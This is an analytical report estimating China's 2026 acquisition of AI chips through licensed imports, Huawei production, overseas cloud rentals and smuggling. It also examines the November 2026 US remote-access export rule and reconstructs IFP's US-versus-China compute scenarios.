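The Huawei totals come from Epoch AI's forecast and Huawei's own revenue expectation. Bernstein made its forecast before Nvidia ended licensed Hopper shipments, so even the lowest result could be too high. China's licensed purchases in 2026 were therefore probably a small fraction of what the cap allowed, at most about 250,000 H100e and possibly very little.

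### IDC's 678,000 Nvidia chips

An IDC survey seems to contradict this. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China between January and June 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier but still 34% of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips, or 28%. These figures come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which relays Reuters' account of the IDC report.

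Bernstein's and IDC's results would be incompatible if both were counting the same chips. For 678,000 chips to be 8% of the annual market, China would have to acquire 8.5 million chips in total, and more if Nvidia shipped any in the second half of the year. IDC's figures imply a market of about two million chips for the first half.

IDC's count of Huawei chips is easier to check. IDC put the 2025 total at about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 and Epoch AI 800,000, though all three may have used some of the same information. If Huawei sells as many chips in the second half of 2026 as in the first, it will sell 1.14 million this year. To reach Epoch's forecast of 1.5 million, it would have to sell 62% more in the second half than in the first. That is possible, because the 950PR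 was not due to reach full shipments until the second half.

According to the survey, all Chinese companies together shipped 1.65 million cards in 2025. Huawei's Chinese competitors shipped about 840,000 of these, slightly more than Huawei. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped 116,000 each. Bernstein estimated that the other Chinese designers provided half as much computing power as Huawei that year. Both estimates can be right if the other designers' average card was about half as powerful as Huawei's.

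IDC's Nvidia count, by contrast, doesn't match the company's own account of its sales. The Decoder reports that IDC counted roughly 2.2 million Nvidia cards in China in 2025. The 44% fall in the first half of 2026 makes it possible to divide that total between the two halves of 2025:

- First half: 678,000 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.2 million
- Second half: 2.2 million − 1.2 million ≈ 1.0 million

IDC therefore seems to have counted about a million Nvidia cards in the second half of 2025, when Nvidia reported almost no data-centre chip sales to China. The two IDC reports may define the market slightly differently, but that is unlikely to account for a million cards. IDC must be including chips that Nvidia didn't sell to Chinese data-centre customers during those months.

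IDC's count of Nvidia shipments in China could include H20s that server makers bought before the April 2025 restrictions and delivered in finished machines months later. It may also include graphics cards that are weak enough to sell without a licence but that customers use for AI, or restricted chips smuggled into China. IDC didn't specify which products make up Nvidia's share or whether they include the B200 and B300, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (箫雨, 2026).

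The amount of computing power in 678,000 chips depends almost entirely on which models they are:

| If all 678,000 were | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H20s | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| H200s | 1 | 680,000 |
| B300s in 8-chip servers | 2.3 | 1.5 million |

The actual mix of chips is unknown, so the total could be much less or much more than Huawei's output in the same six months. Most of the chips were probably not licensed H200s. At $27,000 each, 678,000 H200s would have brought Nvidia $18 billion in half a year, which is hard to reconcile with the Associated Press's report in June that H200 sales had stalled.

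IDC's 34% and Huang's zero can both be accurate, because Huang was speaking in October 2025 about the business Nvidia had lost, while IDC counted Nvidia chips shipped in China in 2026, however they got there. Adding IDC's figure to a separate estimate of smuggled chips would count any smuggled chips in the survey twice.

### Computing power that never enters China

A cloud provider in Malaysia can buy B300s, install them locally and rent them to a developer in Beijing, who sends instructions and data over the internet. Chinese companies can also rent chips in the United States.

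For Chinese companies, renting chips has a legal advantage over owning them abroad, because the cloud provider is the one that receives the chips. Since November 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries have needed a licence to receive advanced American chips almost anywhere in the world, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied.

This use doesn't appear in most chip data. Trade statistics record where the chips go, and Nvidia's accounts record who pays for them. In the October quarter, Nvidia's revenue from AI cloud providers, industrial companies and other businesses rose 195% to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Some of those cloud providers may have Chinese customers, but the revenue figures don't identify them. IDC's survey covers only shipments in China.

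Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a database of estimates, in H100e, of how much computing power leading AI developers use for research, training and running models, whoever owns the chips. On this basis, the rented B300s in Malaysia count towards the Chinese developer's total rather than the cloud provider's.

Rented computing power also has to be measured with a unit of time, such as chip-years. A company that rents 10,000 chips for three months gets 2,500 chip-years of computing and keeps no chips afterward, whereas a company that buys them can use them for years. Renting can therefore let a company train as much this year as buying would, without adding to its stock of chips.

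Estimates of how much computing power Chinese companies rent are very weak. BIS did not quantify it when it restricted the practice in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). Individual cases, such as DeepSeek's access to Blackwells through the cloud, show that Chinese companies rent advanced chips but not how many.

It is possible to work out how much renting would matter. Nvidia is on course to sell about 21 to 25 million H100e in 2026. If a quarter goes to customers in partner countries, as IFP assumes, those countries will gain roughly 5.8 million H100e. The table shows what Chinese companies would gain by renting various shares of that amount for a full year:

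| Share rented to Chinese companies | H100e | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120,000 | 13% |
| 5% | 290,000 | 33% |
| 10% | 580,000 | 65% |
| 15% | 860,000 | 98% |

These shares are illustrative because the real share is unknown. The calculation also leaves out older chips, chips from other American designers and computing power in the United States. Nvidia's American customers would gain about 17 million H100e, so renting 1% of that to Chinese companies would provide 170,000 H100e. If Chinese companies rent more than a few percent of the foreign supply, renting probably gives them more computing power than licensed purchases did in 2026.

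### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS restricted this route in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it wanted to prevent companies from circumventing the chip controls through data centres in third countries. An interim final rule applies immediately, but BIS will accept comments on this one until 19 January 2027 and can still revise it. The same rule also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

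The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS will have to administer it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS.

The main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that computing power is significant above a total TPP of 12 million.

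That is a small amount of hardware. Dividing 12 million by each chip's TPP gives the largest number of chips that a data centre can provide without crossing the threshold:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips below or at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300, 8-chip server | 54,000 | 222 |
| GB300, 72-chip rack | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 |

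The Rubin figure assumes that each chip performs 35,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, the number Epoch AI gives. One 72-chip Rubin rack would stay below the threshold, but two would exceed it. A company can run models for customers on that much hardware but couldn't train a leading model on it in a reasonable time.

The limit also applies to linked data centres, which share resources and balance workloads over a network as a single system, so a cloud provider can't avoid it simply by spreading the chips across several buildings. A Chinese company would have to rent from more than 1,300 unlinked data centres, each with 757 H200s, to obtain one million H100e without exceeding the limit.

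The control also covers chips that are already installed. A provider that bought chips for other customers may need a licence if it later wants to rent more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies. Providers that were already supplying significant computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence, or they risk being unable to buy restricted chips in future.

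A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips that go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will divert them. Morrison Foerster notes that the provision excludes buyers with American headquarters or an American parent if the seller reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a country licence, but it can't rent unlimited capacity there to a Chinese customer because the 12 million TPP threshold applies worldwide.

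It is unclear how the rule applies to some uses. It contains an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show someone. This exception could matter a great deal to Chinese companies with large international apps, depending on how BIS interprets it. The rule's effect on data centres inside the United States is also less certain, because the licence requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers, and a domestic sale of chips may not be any of these.

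It is also unclear whether all earlier renting was lawful. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS made several "contestable assertions" about the legal status of past data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If BIS is right, some of the computing power that Chinese companies rented before November may have involved export violations. An estimate that separates lawful from unlawful access would then have to count that computing power as unlawful, but the total China obtained would not change.

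### What the rule can change in 2026

The rule can have only a small effect on the computing power that Chinese companies rent in 2026, because it is in force for only the last 43 days of the year. If Chinese companies rented the same amount every day and every provider cut them off on 19 November, their total for the year would fall by 12%. The actual fall is probably smaller, because the 90-day period lets existing customers continue into February while providers apply for licences.

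The licence requirement could affect new data centres sooner. Chips for the five listed countries now need a licence before delivery unless the buyer is American. Shipments already on their way are exempt for only 30 days, and only if they meet certain conditions. Some chips that Malaysian or Singaporean companies expected in December may therefore arrive in 2027 or go to other buyers.

This wouldn't reduce the number of chips that American companies produce. Memory and packaging were so scarce in 2026 that Nvidia could probably sell a delayed chip to another buyer. On 17 November, the day after BIS filed the rule for public inspection, Nvidia forecast higher revenue for the January quarter, so management evidently didn't expect the new licences to reduce sales much.

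The effect on China could be much larger in 2027. Nvidia ended licensed Hopper shipments to China in the same week that the remote-access rule took effect, so Chinese companies now have less access to American chips at home and abroad. How much computing power they lose depends on how many licences BIS grants to cloud providers and whether it can detect providers that keep serving Chinese customers without one. A provider could also keep each Chinese customer's capacity in a small, separate data centre, but that would not help much if the customer needs thousands of chips working together.

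## Estimates of smuggled chips

The remaining route into China is smuggling, and neither sellers nor buyers publish figures for it. Analysts estimate its scale using prosecutions and press investigations, statistical models that allow for undetected shipments, and mismatches in trade statistics. Investigators have traced nearly 300,000 H100e, but some estimates of the total are well over a million.

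### Documented cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or went to China in 2024 and 2025. It leaves out smuggling attempts known to have failed.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | about 19,000 | about 18,000 |
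| Epoch's total, from unrounded figures | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

The first two cases account for about 90% of the computing power, and both are in dispute.

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men tied to the American server maker Supermicro, including one of its co-founders, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the scheme involved $2.5 billion worth of servers and that most of them went to China, though they specify only $510 million worth that arrived there, in April and May 2025. A firm in Bangkok reportedly received the servers. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that they would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

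Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it hasn't said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, so Chinese customers may have used some of the roughly 50,000 chips the audit didn't find without bringing them into China. Those chips would count as rented computing power.

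Most other cases are much smaller. For example, Quartz (2026) reports one involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Few cases involve other rival states. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a Center for a New American Security paper, cites a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

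Customs seizures and public records reveal very little of the trade. Malaysian officials seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). If each server held eight chips, the total was 576. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure, in October. For *Covert Compute*, a report by the American research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched trade records from 2023 to 2025 and found 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million in total, enough for about 450 chips at $30,000 each. The search could find only shipments whose paperwork named the chips.

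Larger allegations have appeared since Epoch AI compiled its list in April. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a group of Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more than the total in Epoch's table, though both counts may include some of the same chips.

### How Epoch AI allows for undetected smuggling

Epoch AI adjusts the documented total in two directions. Some of the alleged chips may never have reached China, and some chips reached China without anyone noticing:

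total = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

For the first adjustment, Epoch AI assumes that 50% to 100% of the Supermicro servers and 0% to 100% of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips reached China. It also assumes that the allegations as a whole are about 80% accurate. Using the middle of each range lowers the estimate from 282,000 H100e to roughly 150,000.

The second adjustment is much larger. Epoch's median assumption is that investigators and journalists have detected 25% of the smuggling, which multiplies the total by four. Epoch based this partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects the rate to be higher than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. But it allows for anything from 10% to 80%, and this assumption is the main reason its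 final range is so wide. The table shows what the 150,000 H100e becomes at different rates:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 33% | 450,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

This simplified version comes close to Epoch AI's own result, a median of 530,000 H100e with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and records the totals.

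A detection rate based on tax evasion may not suit chip smuggling, where two cases make up most of the known volume. Multiplying those cases by four assumes that unreported smuggling equals about six more of the same size. That is too many if large operations are easier to notice than small ones. However, the later report of 240,000 chips suggests that operations of this size can go unreported for a long time, so the assumption is plausible. The result is less sensitive to the dispute over Megaspeed. If all of Megaspeed's chips stayed outside China, the simplified total at a 25% detection rate would fall from 600,000 to about 430,000.

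### Counting sellers inside China

The second half of Epoch's model starts from the Chinese market, where selling restricted chips is legal and vendors advertise openly. Grunewald and Fist developed the method for CNAS to estimate smuggling in 2024, multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sold in a year.

The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 vendors and spoken to 25 of them. Some could be fake and others might not advertise, so Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150. For sales per vendor, they used 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or about 200 to 12,000 a year. The middle of each range, on a scale of multiples, gives:

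75 vendors × 1,560 chips ≈ 120,000 chips

The estimate depends far more on sales per vendor than on the number of vendors. Seventy-five vendors would sell 15,000 chips in total at 200 each, but 900,000 at 12,000 each. The news reports suggested an average of about 200, the bottom of the range. Grunewald and Fist used much higher figures because a few reported deals involved thousands of chips.

They also considered that foreign cloud companies might order chips in bulk and pass many on to China, but gave this only a 20% chance of being a major route in 2024. Their final median estimate was 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Since then, the largest documented cases have involved big corporate buyers, so the estimate may be based on too low a weight for bulk orders.

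As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per chip listing. Applying those averages to all the listings gives a total of nearly 100,000 chips. They considered this evidence unreliable, since listings can be fake and large buyers probably don't buy through these sites.

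Epoch AI extended the vendor method to 2025. It allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the US government had restricted the H20 and the Financial Times found one company that had reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. It also assumed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors or brokers whom journalists could find. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

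Epoch AI averages the two halves of the model, giving more weight to the case-based half, to get a median estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is still closer to the vendor-based figure because both distributions have a long tail of high values, and averaging random draws from them raises the median. The averaging also partly explains the narrower range.

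| Year | Smuggled chips | H100e | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.29 million |

Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds in 2025, while their computing power tripled because about half were Blackwells. An earlier estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, put the total through 2025 at about 450,000 H100e. That is well within Epoch's range, but the agreement is weak evidence because both estimates build on the CNAS model.

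### What trade statistics can show

A server that goes from Taiwan to China should appear in both places' trade statistics. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, found that the value of server imports from Taiwan that China records is 75 times the value of server exports to China that Taiwan records.

Such figures never match exactly, even when nobody breaks the law. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Malaysian company buys a Taiwanese server and later sends it to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. Goods can also leave in one year and arrive in the next. The 75-fold gap therefore shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but it doesn't show how many contain AI chips, because one customs code covers both AI servers and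 the ordinary servers that China can buy freely.

The average price helps separate the two. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of server shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia by the number of units and got $350,000 to $450,000 each. That is close to the price of an AI server with eight H200s, which IFP puts at $400,000 to $500,000 in May 2025. The average rose sharply in 2026, to more than the average for servers going to the United States.

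If an ordinary server costs $15,000 and an AI server $500,000, an average price of $400,000 means that about 79% of the units are AI servers, which make up 99% of the value. If the AI machines are instead 72-chip racks at $3.8 million each, they need to be only 10% of the units to make up 97% of the value. In both cases, nearly all the money would be for AI hardware.

Some high-priced shipments may have been legal, because China also imports some AI chips under licence. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government agreed to allow those sales in December 2025. Installed in servers, they would be worth $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion. But few of them are likely to have come through Malaysia or Indonesia, because licensed H200s normally have to ship from the United States.

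Nanos and colleagues value the suspect shipments in 2026 at $11 billion or more. At IFP's estimate of $530,000 for a server with eight B300s, that amount would buy about 166,000 B300s, or 380,000 H100e. At the average price in Epoch's Supermicro entry, about $17,700 per H100e, it would buy 620,000 H100e.

This range could be too high, because Nanos and colleagues say only that "many" of the shipments were direct imports into China. It could also be too low, because they published the figure on 4 December, before the year's statistics were complete, and they believe the largest source of smuggled chips is re-exports from the United States.

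Epoch AI has used trade data in a similar way for 2024 and 2025. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those years, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the same two prices, the $3.2 billion gap would buy 110,000 to 180,000 H100e, about a sixth to a quarter of Epoch's estimate for all routes.

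### Converting 1.5 gigawatts into chips

Nanos and colleagues also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. This is a running total rather than an amount for 2026, and it relies partly on private data. SemiAnalysis has long found that more chips leave the factories than it can locate in data centres outside China. Some of the chips it can't locate could be in warehouses or in data centres it doesn't know about.

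Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips by assuming one kilowatt per chip. That is probably too low, because the server's processors, fans and networking also use power. IFP says a server with eight H200s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, which is 1.28 kilowatts per chip. The table also includes B200s, at an assumed 1.8 kilowatts each, and shows the effect of adding 30% for cooling and other data-centre equipment.

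| Type of chip | Power per chip (kW) | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, server only | 1.28 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| H200, with cooling | 1.66 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| B200, server only | 1.8 | 830,000 | 1.9 million |
| B200, with cooling | 2.34 | 640,000 | 1.5 million |

The gigawatts therefore correspond to about 0.9 to 1.9 million H100e. If Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled through 2025 is right, smugglers would have brought in another 0.2 to 1.2 million in 2026. The trade data's estimate of 380,000 to 620,000 H100e falls within that range, but the range is so wide that the overlap is only weak evidence for the estimate.

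### How Nvidia and officials have responded

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that one Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026)). He blamed leaks in a "complicated and vast" supply chain but gave no estimate of the amount in the quoted remarks. Nvidia had argued earlier that illicit trade burdened its business rather than benefiting it.

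In March, after the Supermicro charges, two senators asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Huang's earlier remarks had misled the officials who approved Nvidia's export licences.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) summarises the government's account of the Megaspeed investigation. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and requested Nvidia's records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. The Justice Department's public statement doesn't accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

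The government has not published a total for smuggled chips that could replace the outside estimates. Grunewald and Fist attribute this partly to BIS's limited resources. BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. The companies that sell the chips also have little legal incentive to find out where they end up.

### Forecasting 2026 from a 4% share

IFP needed a figure for 2026 before the year had begun, so it assumed that smugglers would take the same share of American output as in 2024. It calculated the share from the CNAS median:

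1. If all 140,000 chips were H100s, they equalled 37,000 B300e.
2. Nvidia made 554,000 B300e in 2024. Dividing by its 60% share of CoWoS packaging gives 923,000 for all American designers.
3. 37,000 ÷ 923,000 = 4%.
4. 4% of the 6.89 million B300e that IFP expected in 2026 is 276,000 B300e, or about 1.05 million H100e.

The first step overstates the CNAS estimate because about a third of the chips in the CNAS model are A100s, an older and weaker chip. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100e. With that figure, the share is 2.9% and the 2026 forecast falls to about 200,000 B300e.

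IFP also used only the median estimate from the CNAS model. The model's 90% range is 13,000 to 599,000 H100e, or 0.4% to 17% of American output in 2024. Applying those shares to 2026 output gives 100,000 to 4.5 million smuggled H100e.

The newer estimates make it possible to test whether the share is constant. The table uses IFP's figures for American output, converted to H100e.

| Year and source | Smuggled H100e | US output (H100e) | Share |
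|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, IFP from CNAS | 140,000 | 3.5 million | 4.0% |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 159,000 | 3.5 million | 4.5% |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 480,000 | 13.9 million | 3.5% |
| 2026, from the $11 billion in trade data | 380,000–620,000 | 26.1 million | 1.5–2.4% |

Epoch's medians for 2024 and 2025 are consistent with a share of about 4%, though the 2025 range is 1.4% to 9.3%. The share for 2026 is lower, but it includes only what SemiAnalysis could see in public trade statistics.

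The share of chips smuggled into China has changed over time. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds to a few thousand restricted chips would reach China in 2023, a fraction of one percent of output. Smuggling grew quickly after the US government tightened its rules that October, so policy changes can affect the amount of smuggling more than the number of chips Nvidia makes does.

Licensed H200s could have reduced demand for smuggled chips in 2026, but few arrived. The Supermicro prosecution may have disrupted one of the largest known smuggling operations. Late in the year, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, but that instruction and BIS's November rule came too late to affect most of the year's shipments.

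Another way to extend Epoch's figures is to assume that the number of smuggled chips grows by two-thirds again, to about 465,000. If all were Blackwells, they would provide 1.1 to 1.2 million H100e, slightly more than IFP forecast. The trade data directly supports only about half that amount. IFP's 276,000 B300e is still plausible for 2026, but reaching it would require a large flow through routes that don't show up in the Southeast Asian statistics.

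## Scenario studies that set US supply against Chinese acquisition

In late 2025, while the US government was deciding which chips Nvidia could sell to China, IFP published two studies that estimate the US lead for 2026. IFP divided the computing power that American buyers gain in the year by the amount China gains. The ratios range from a 49-fold US advantage to a slight Chinese lead, mainly because IFP varied the number of American chips that reach China.

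### Rebuilding the Blackwell scenarios

IFP's October study was about the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia was lobbying to sell to China. It would have had one logic die and four stacks of memory, half as many as a B300, and so about half the performance. Its reported price was also roughly half, at $22,500. Chinese companies could have made up for the weaker chip by buying more of them. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would need twice the networking hardware of an equally powerful B300 cluster, 10% more spending on servers and 20% less on energy. Weighting each item by its share of a B300 cluster's cost gives a premium of 24%, which IFP rounds to 20%:

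0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

The ratio itself needs only a few inputs. IFP assumed that American designers would produce 6.89 million B300e, that American buyers would get 75% of whatever China didn't, and that Chinese companies would make 167,000 B300e of their own. The remaining input, *x*, is the amount of American computing power that goes to China, in millions of B300e. If supply is elastic, American companies make extra chips for China and nobody else loses any:

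ratio = 0.75 × 6.89 ÷ (0.167 + *x*)

If supply is inelastic, China's chips come out of a fixed total:

ratio = 0.75 × (6.89 − *x*) ÷ (0.167 + *x*)

With no exports and no smuggling, *x* is zero and both formulas give 5.17 ÷ 0.167 = 31. If there are still no approved exports but smugglers take 4% of planned output, or 276,000 B300e, the ratio falls to 5.17 ÷ 0.443 = 11.7 with elastic supply and 4.96 ÷ 0.443 = 11.2 with inelastic supply, which cuts the US lead by more than 60%.

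The table covers all nine of IFP's scenarios. The first row is one scenario, because elasticity makes no difference when China gets nothing.

| Scenario | American chips that China gets | Millions of B300e | US advantage, elastic | US advantage, inelastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | None | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, some smuggling | 4% of all planned output | 0.28 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
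| Conservative exports | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline exports | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Aggressive exports | 45% of all planned output | 3.10 | 1.6 | 0.9 (China leads by 1.1) |

The two formulas reproduce every ratio IFP published, with one correction. For aggressive exports with elastic supply, IFP writes that China buys 31% of planned output, but that would give a ratio of 2.2 instead of the published 1.6. The 31% is China's share of sales after American companies have made the extra chips (45 ÷ 145 = 31%).

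IFP took the 26% from China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 export controls. It based the 45% on the chipmaking equipment industry. In 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled that equipment with government subsidies, and several foreign suppliers got well over 40% of their revenue from China. IFP assumed that Chinese buyers might stockpile AI chips in the same way.

The aggressive scenario with inelastic supply is the only one in which China gains more computing power than the United States, and its assumptions are extreme. Google and Amazon, which mostly rent out their own chips, would have to sell 45% of them to Chinese companies or build large data centres in China. American buyers would have to accept losing almost half their supply. At the B30A's price, 3.1 million B300e would cost about $140 billion. Jensen Huang put the whole Chinese AI chip market at $50 billion, and Alibaba,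 one of China's biggest AI investors, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years, according to congressional testimony by Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution. The conservative scenario would cost about $51 billion, which is much closer to what Chinese buyers might spend.

IFP uses "inelastic" more broadly than usual, to cover both cases where factories can't make more chips and cases where Chinese customers stop renting from American cloud companies because they can now buy chips themselves. In the second case, factories might have spare capacity, and American companies would buy fewer chips only because they had lost customers. For 2026, the shortage of memory and packaging is reason enough to prefer the inelastic results.

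The estimate of Chinese production matters less the more American chips China gets. Doubling the estimate to 334,000 B300e would cut the ratio without exports from 31 to 15, but would lower the baseline ratio with elastic supply only from 2.4 to 2.3. Disputes about Huawei's output therefore matter mainly for the headline figure, which assumes no exports.

IFP says the 75/25 split between American and partner-country buyers follows current trends. Giving American buyers 70% or 80% instead would change the ratio from 31 to 29 or 33. Leaving the partner countries' 25% out of both sides of the ratio matters more, since counting it as American would raise the ratio to 41. It is also unclear whether IFP would count an American company's data centre in Malaysia, a partner country, under the American or the partner share.

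### What changed for the H200

President Trump decided in November 2025 not to let Nvidia sell Blackwells to China, and attention moved to the older H200. IFP ran its nine scenarios again in December with the same American output and the same 75/25 split, but changed how much computing power China would get:

- A training cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, so China's money buys only about 70% as much computing power as in the B30A study.
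- The Chinese government offers at most $15 billion in subsidies, because it has less reason to subsidise an older chip.
- Smugglers still bring in some Blackwells, since these remain banned.

IFP also compared chips by their FP8 speed relative to a B300, instead of by TPP. On that measure, Chinese production comes to 250,000 B300e instead of 167,000, and the US advantage without exports or smuggling falls from 31 times to 21 times. It rises to 49 times if American companies can make full use of FP4.

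The study's summary and main text give different ranges for how far unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the US advantage. The summary says it would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7. The main text says between 1.3 and 4.0, or between 2.1 and 6.7 with FP4. Most of the difference arises because the summary combines the bottom of the first range with the top of the FP4 range. The main text also says the range of 1.3 to 4.0 assumes that American companies are using FP4 at scale, but it must mean that they aren't, because using FP4 raises the US advantage.

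That leaves a small conflict between 1.2 and 1.3, and rounding can explain it. The formulas above reproduce the main text's range if smuggling stays at 276,000 B300e and Chinese buyers get two-thirds as much computing power as before, which is what a 50% cost premium implies:

- Conservative exports, elastic supply: 5.17 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.28) = 4.0
- Aggressive exports, inelastic supply: 3.41 ÷ (0.25 + 2.07 + 0.28) = 1.3

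Using 70% instead of two-thirds gives 3.9 and 1.2, so the range to quote is 4.0 to 1.3 if nobody uses FP4.

These exports would amount to between 1.9 million and 5.2 million H200s. The rule BIS issued a month later was much tighter, and IFP estimates that it allows about one million. Putting one million H200s into the same formulas gives a US advantage of 5.1 to 5.6 without FP4.

The inelastic results may still overstate the US advantage. They assume that each unit of computing power China gains takes one unit from other buyers, but IFP's March 2026 study of factory capacity estimated the loss at up to 1.7 units when the gain comes from newly made H200s. At that rate, China would be slightly ahead in the aggressive scenario.

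### Three million H200s

McGuire, writing for CFR, instead assumed that Nvidia would export three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, and asked what China could do with them. To avoid exaggerating the effect of the exports, McGuire compared them with the aggressive forecast for Huawei.

McGuire estimates that three million H200s would equal about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026, based on his forecast of 6.75 million Nvidia chips. If 80% of those chips are B300s and 20% are Rubins, they equal about 32 million H100e by TPP, compared with about three million for the H200s. Measured by FP8 speed, the H200s would equal 12% to 14% of the computing power Nvidia is now likely to sell.

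The same chips would matter far more to China. Huawei would make about 1.3 million H100e in the aggressive case, so the imports would more than triple the total. McGuire estimates that China couldn't make that much computing power in a year on its own until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. His figures imply that without exports, Nvidia makes about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. They also imply that with exports, the Nvidia chips left for everyone else provide about seven times as much as China gets from Huawei and the H200s together.

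McGuire was also concerned about how concentrated the chips would be. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared them equally, each would receive 750,000. A company that put all its chips in one place would have a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest operating in December 2025. Chinese cloud companies might also start building abroad. McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a large AI data centre outside China, and attributed this mainly to the shortage of chips.

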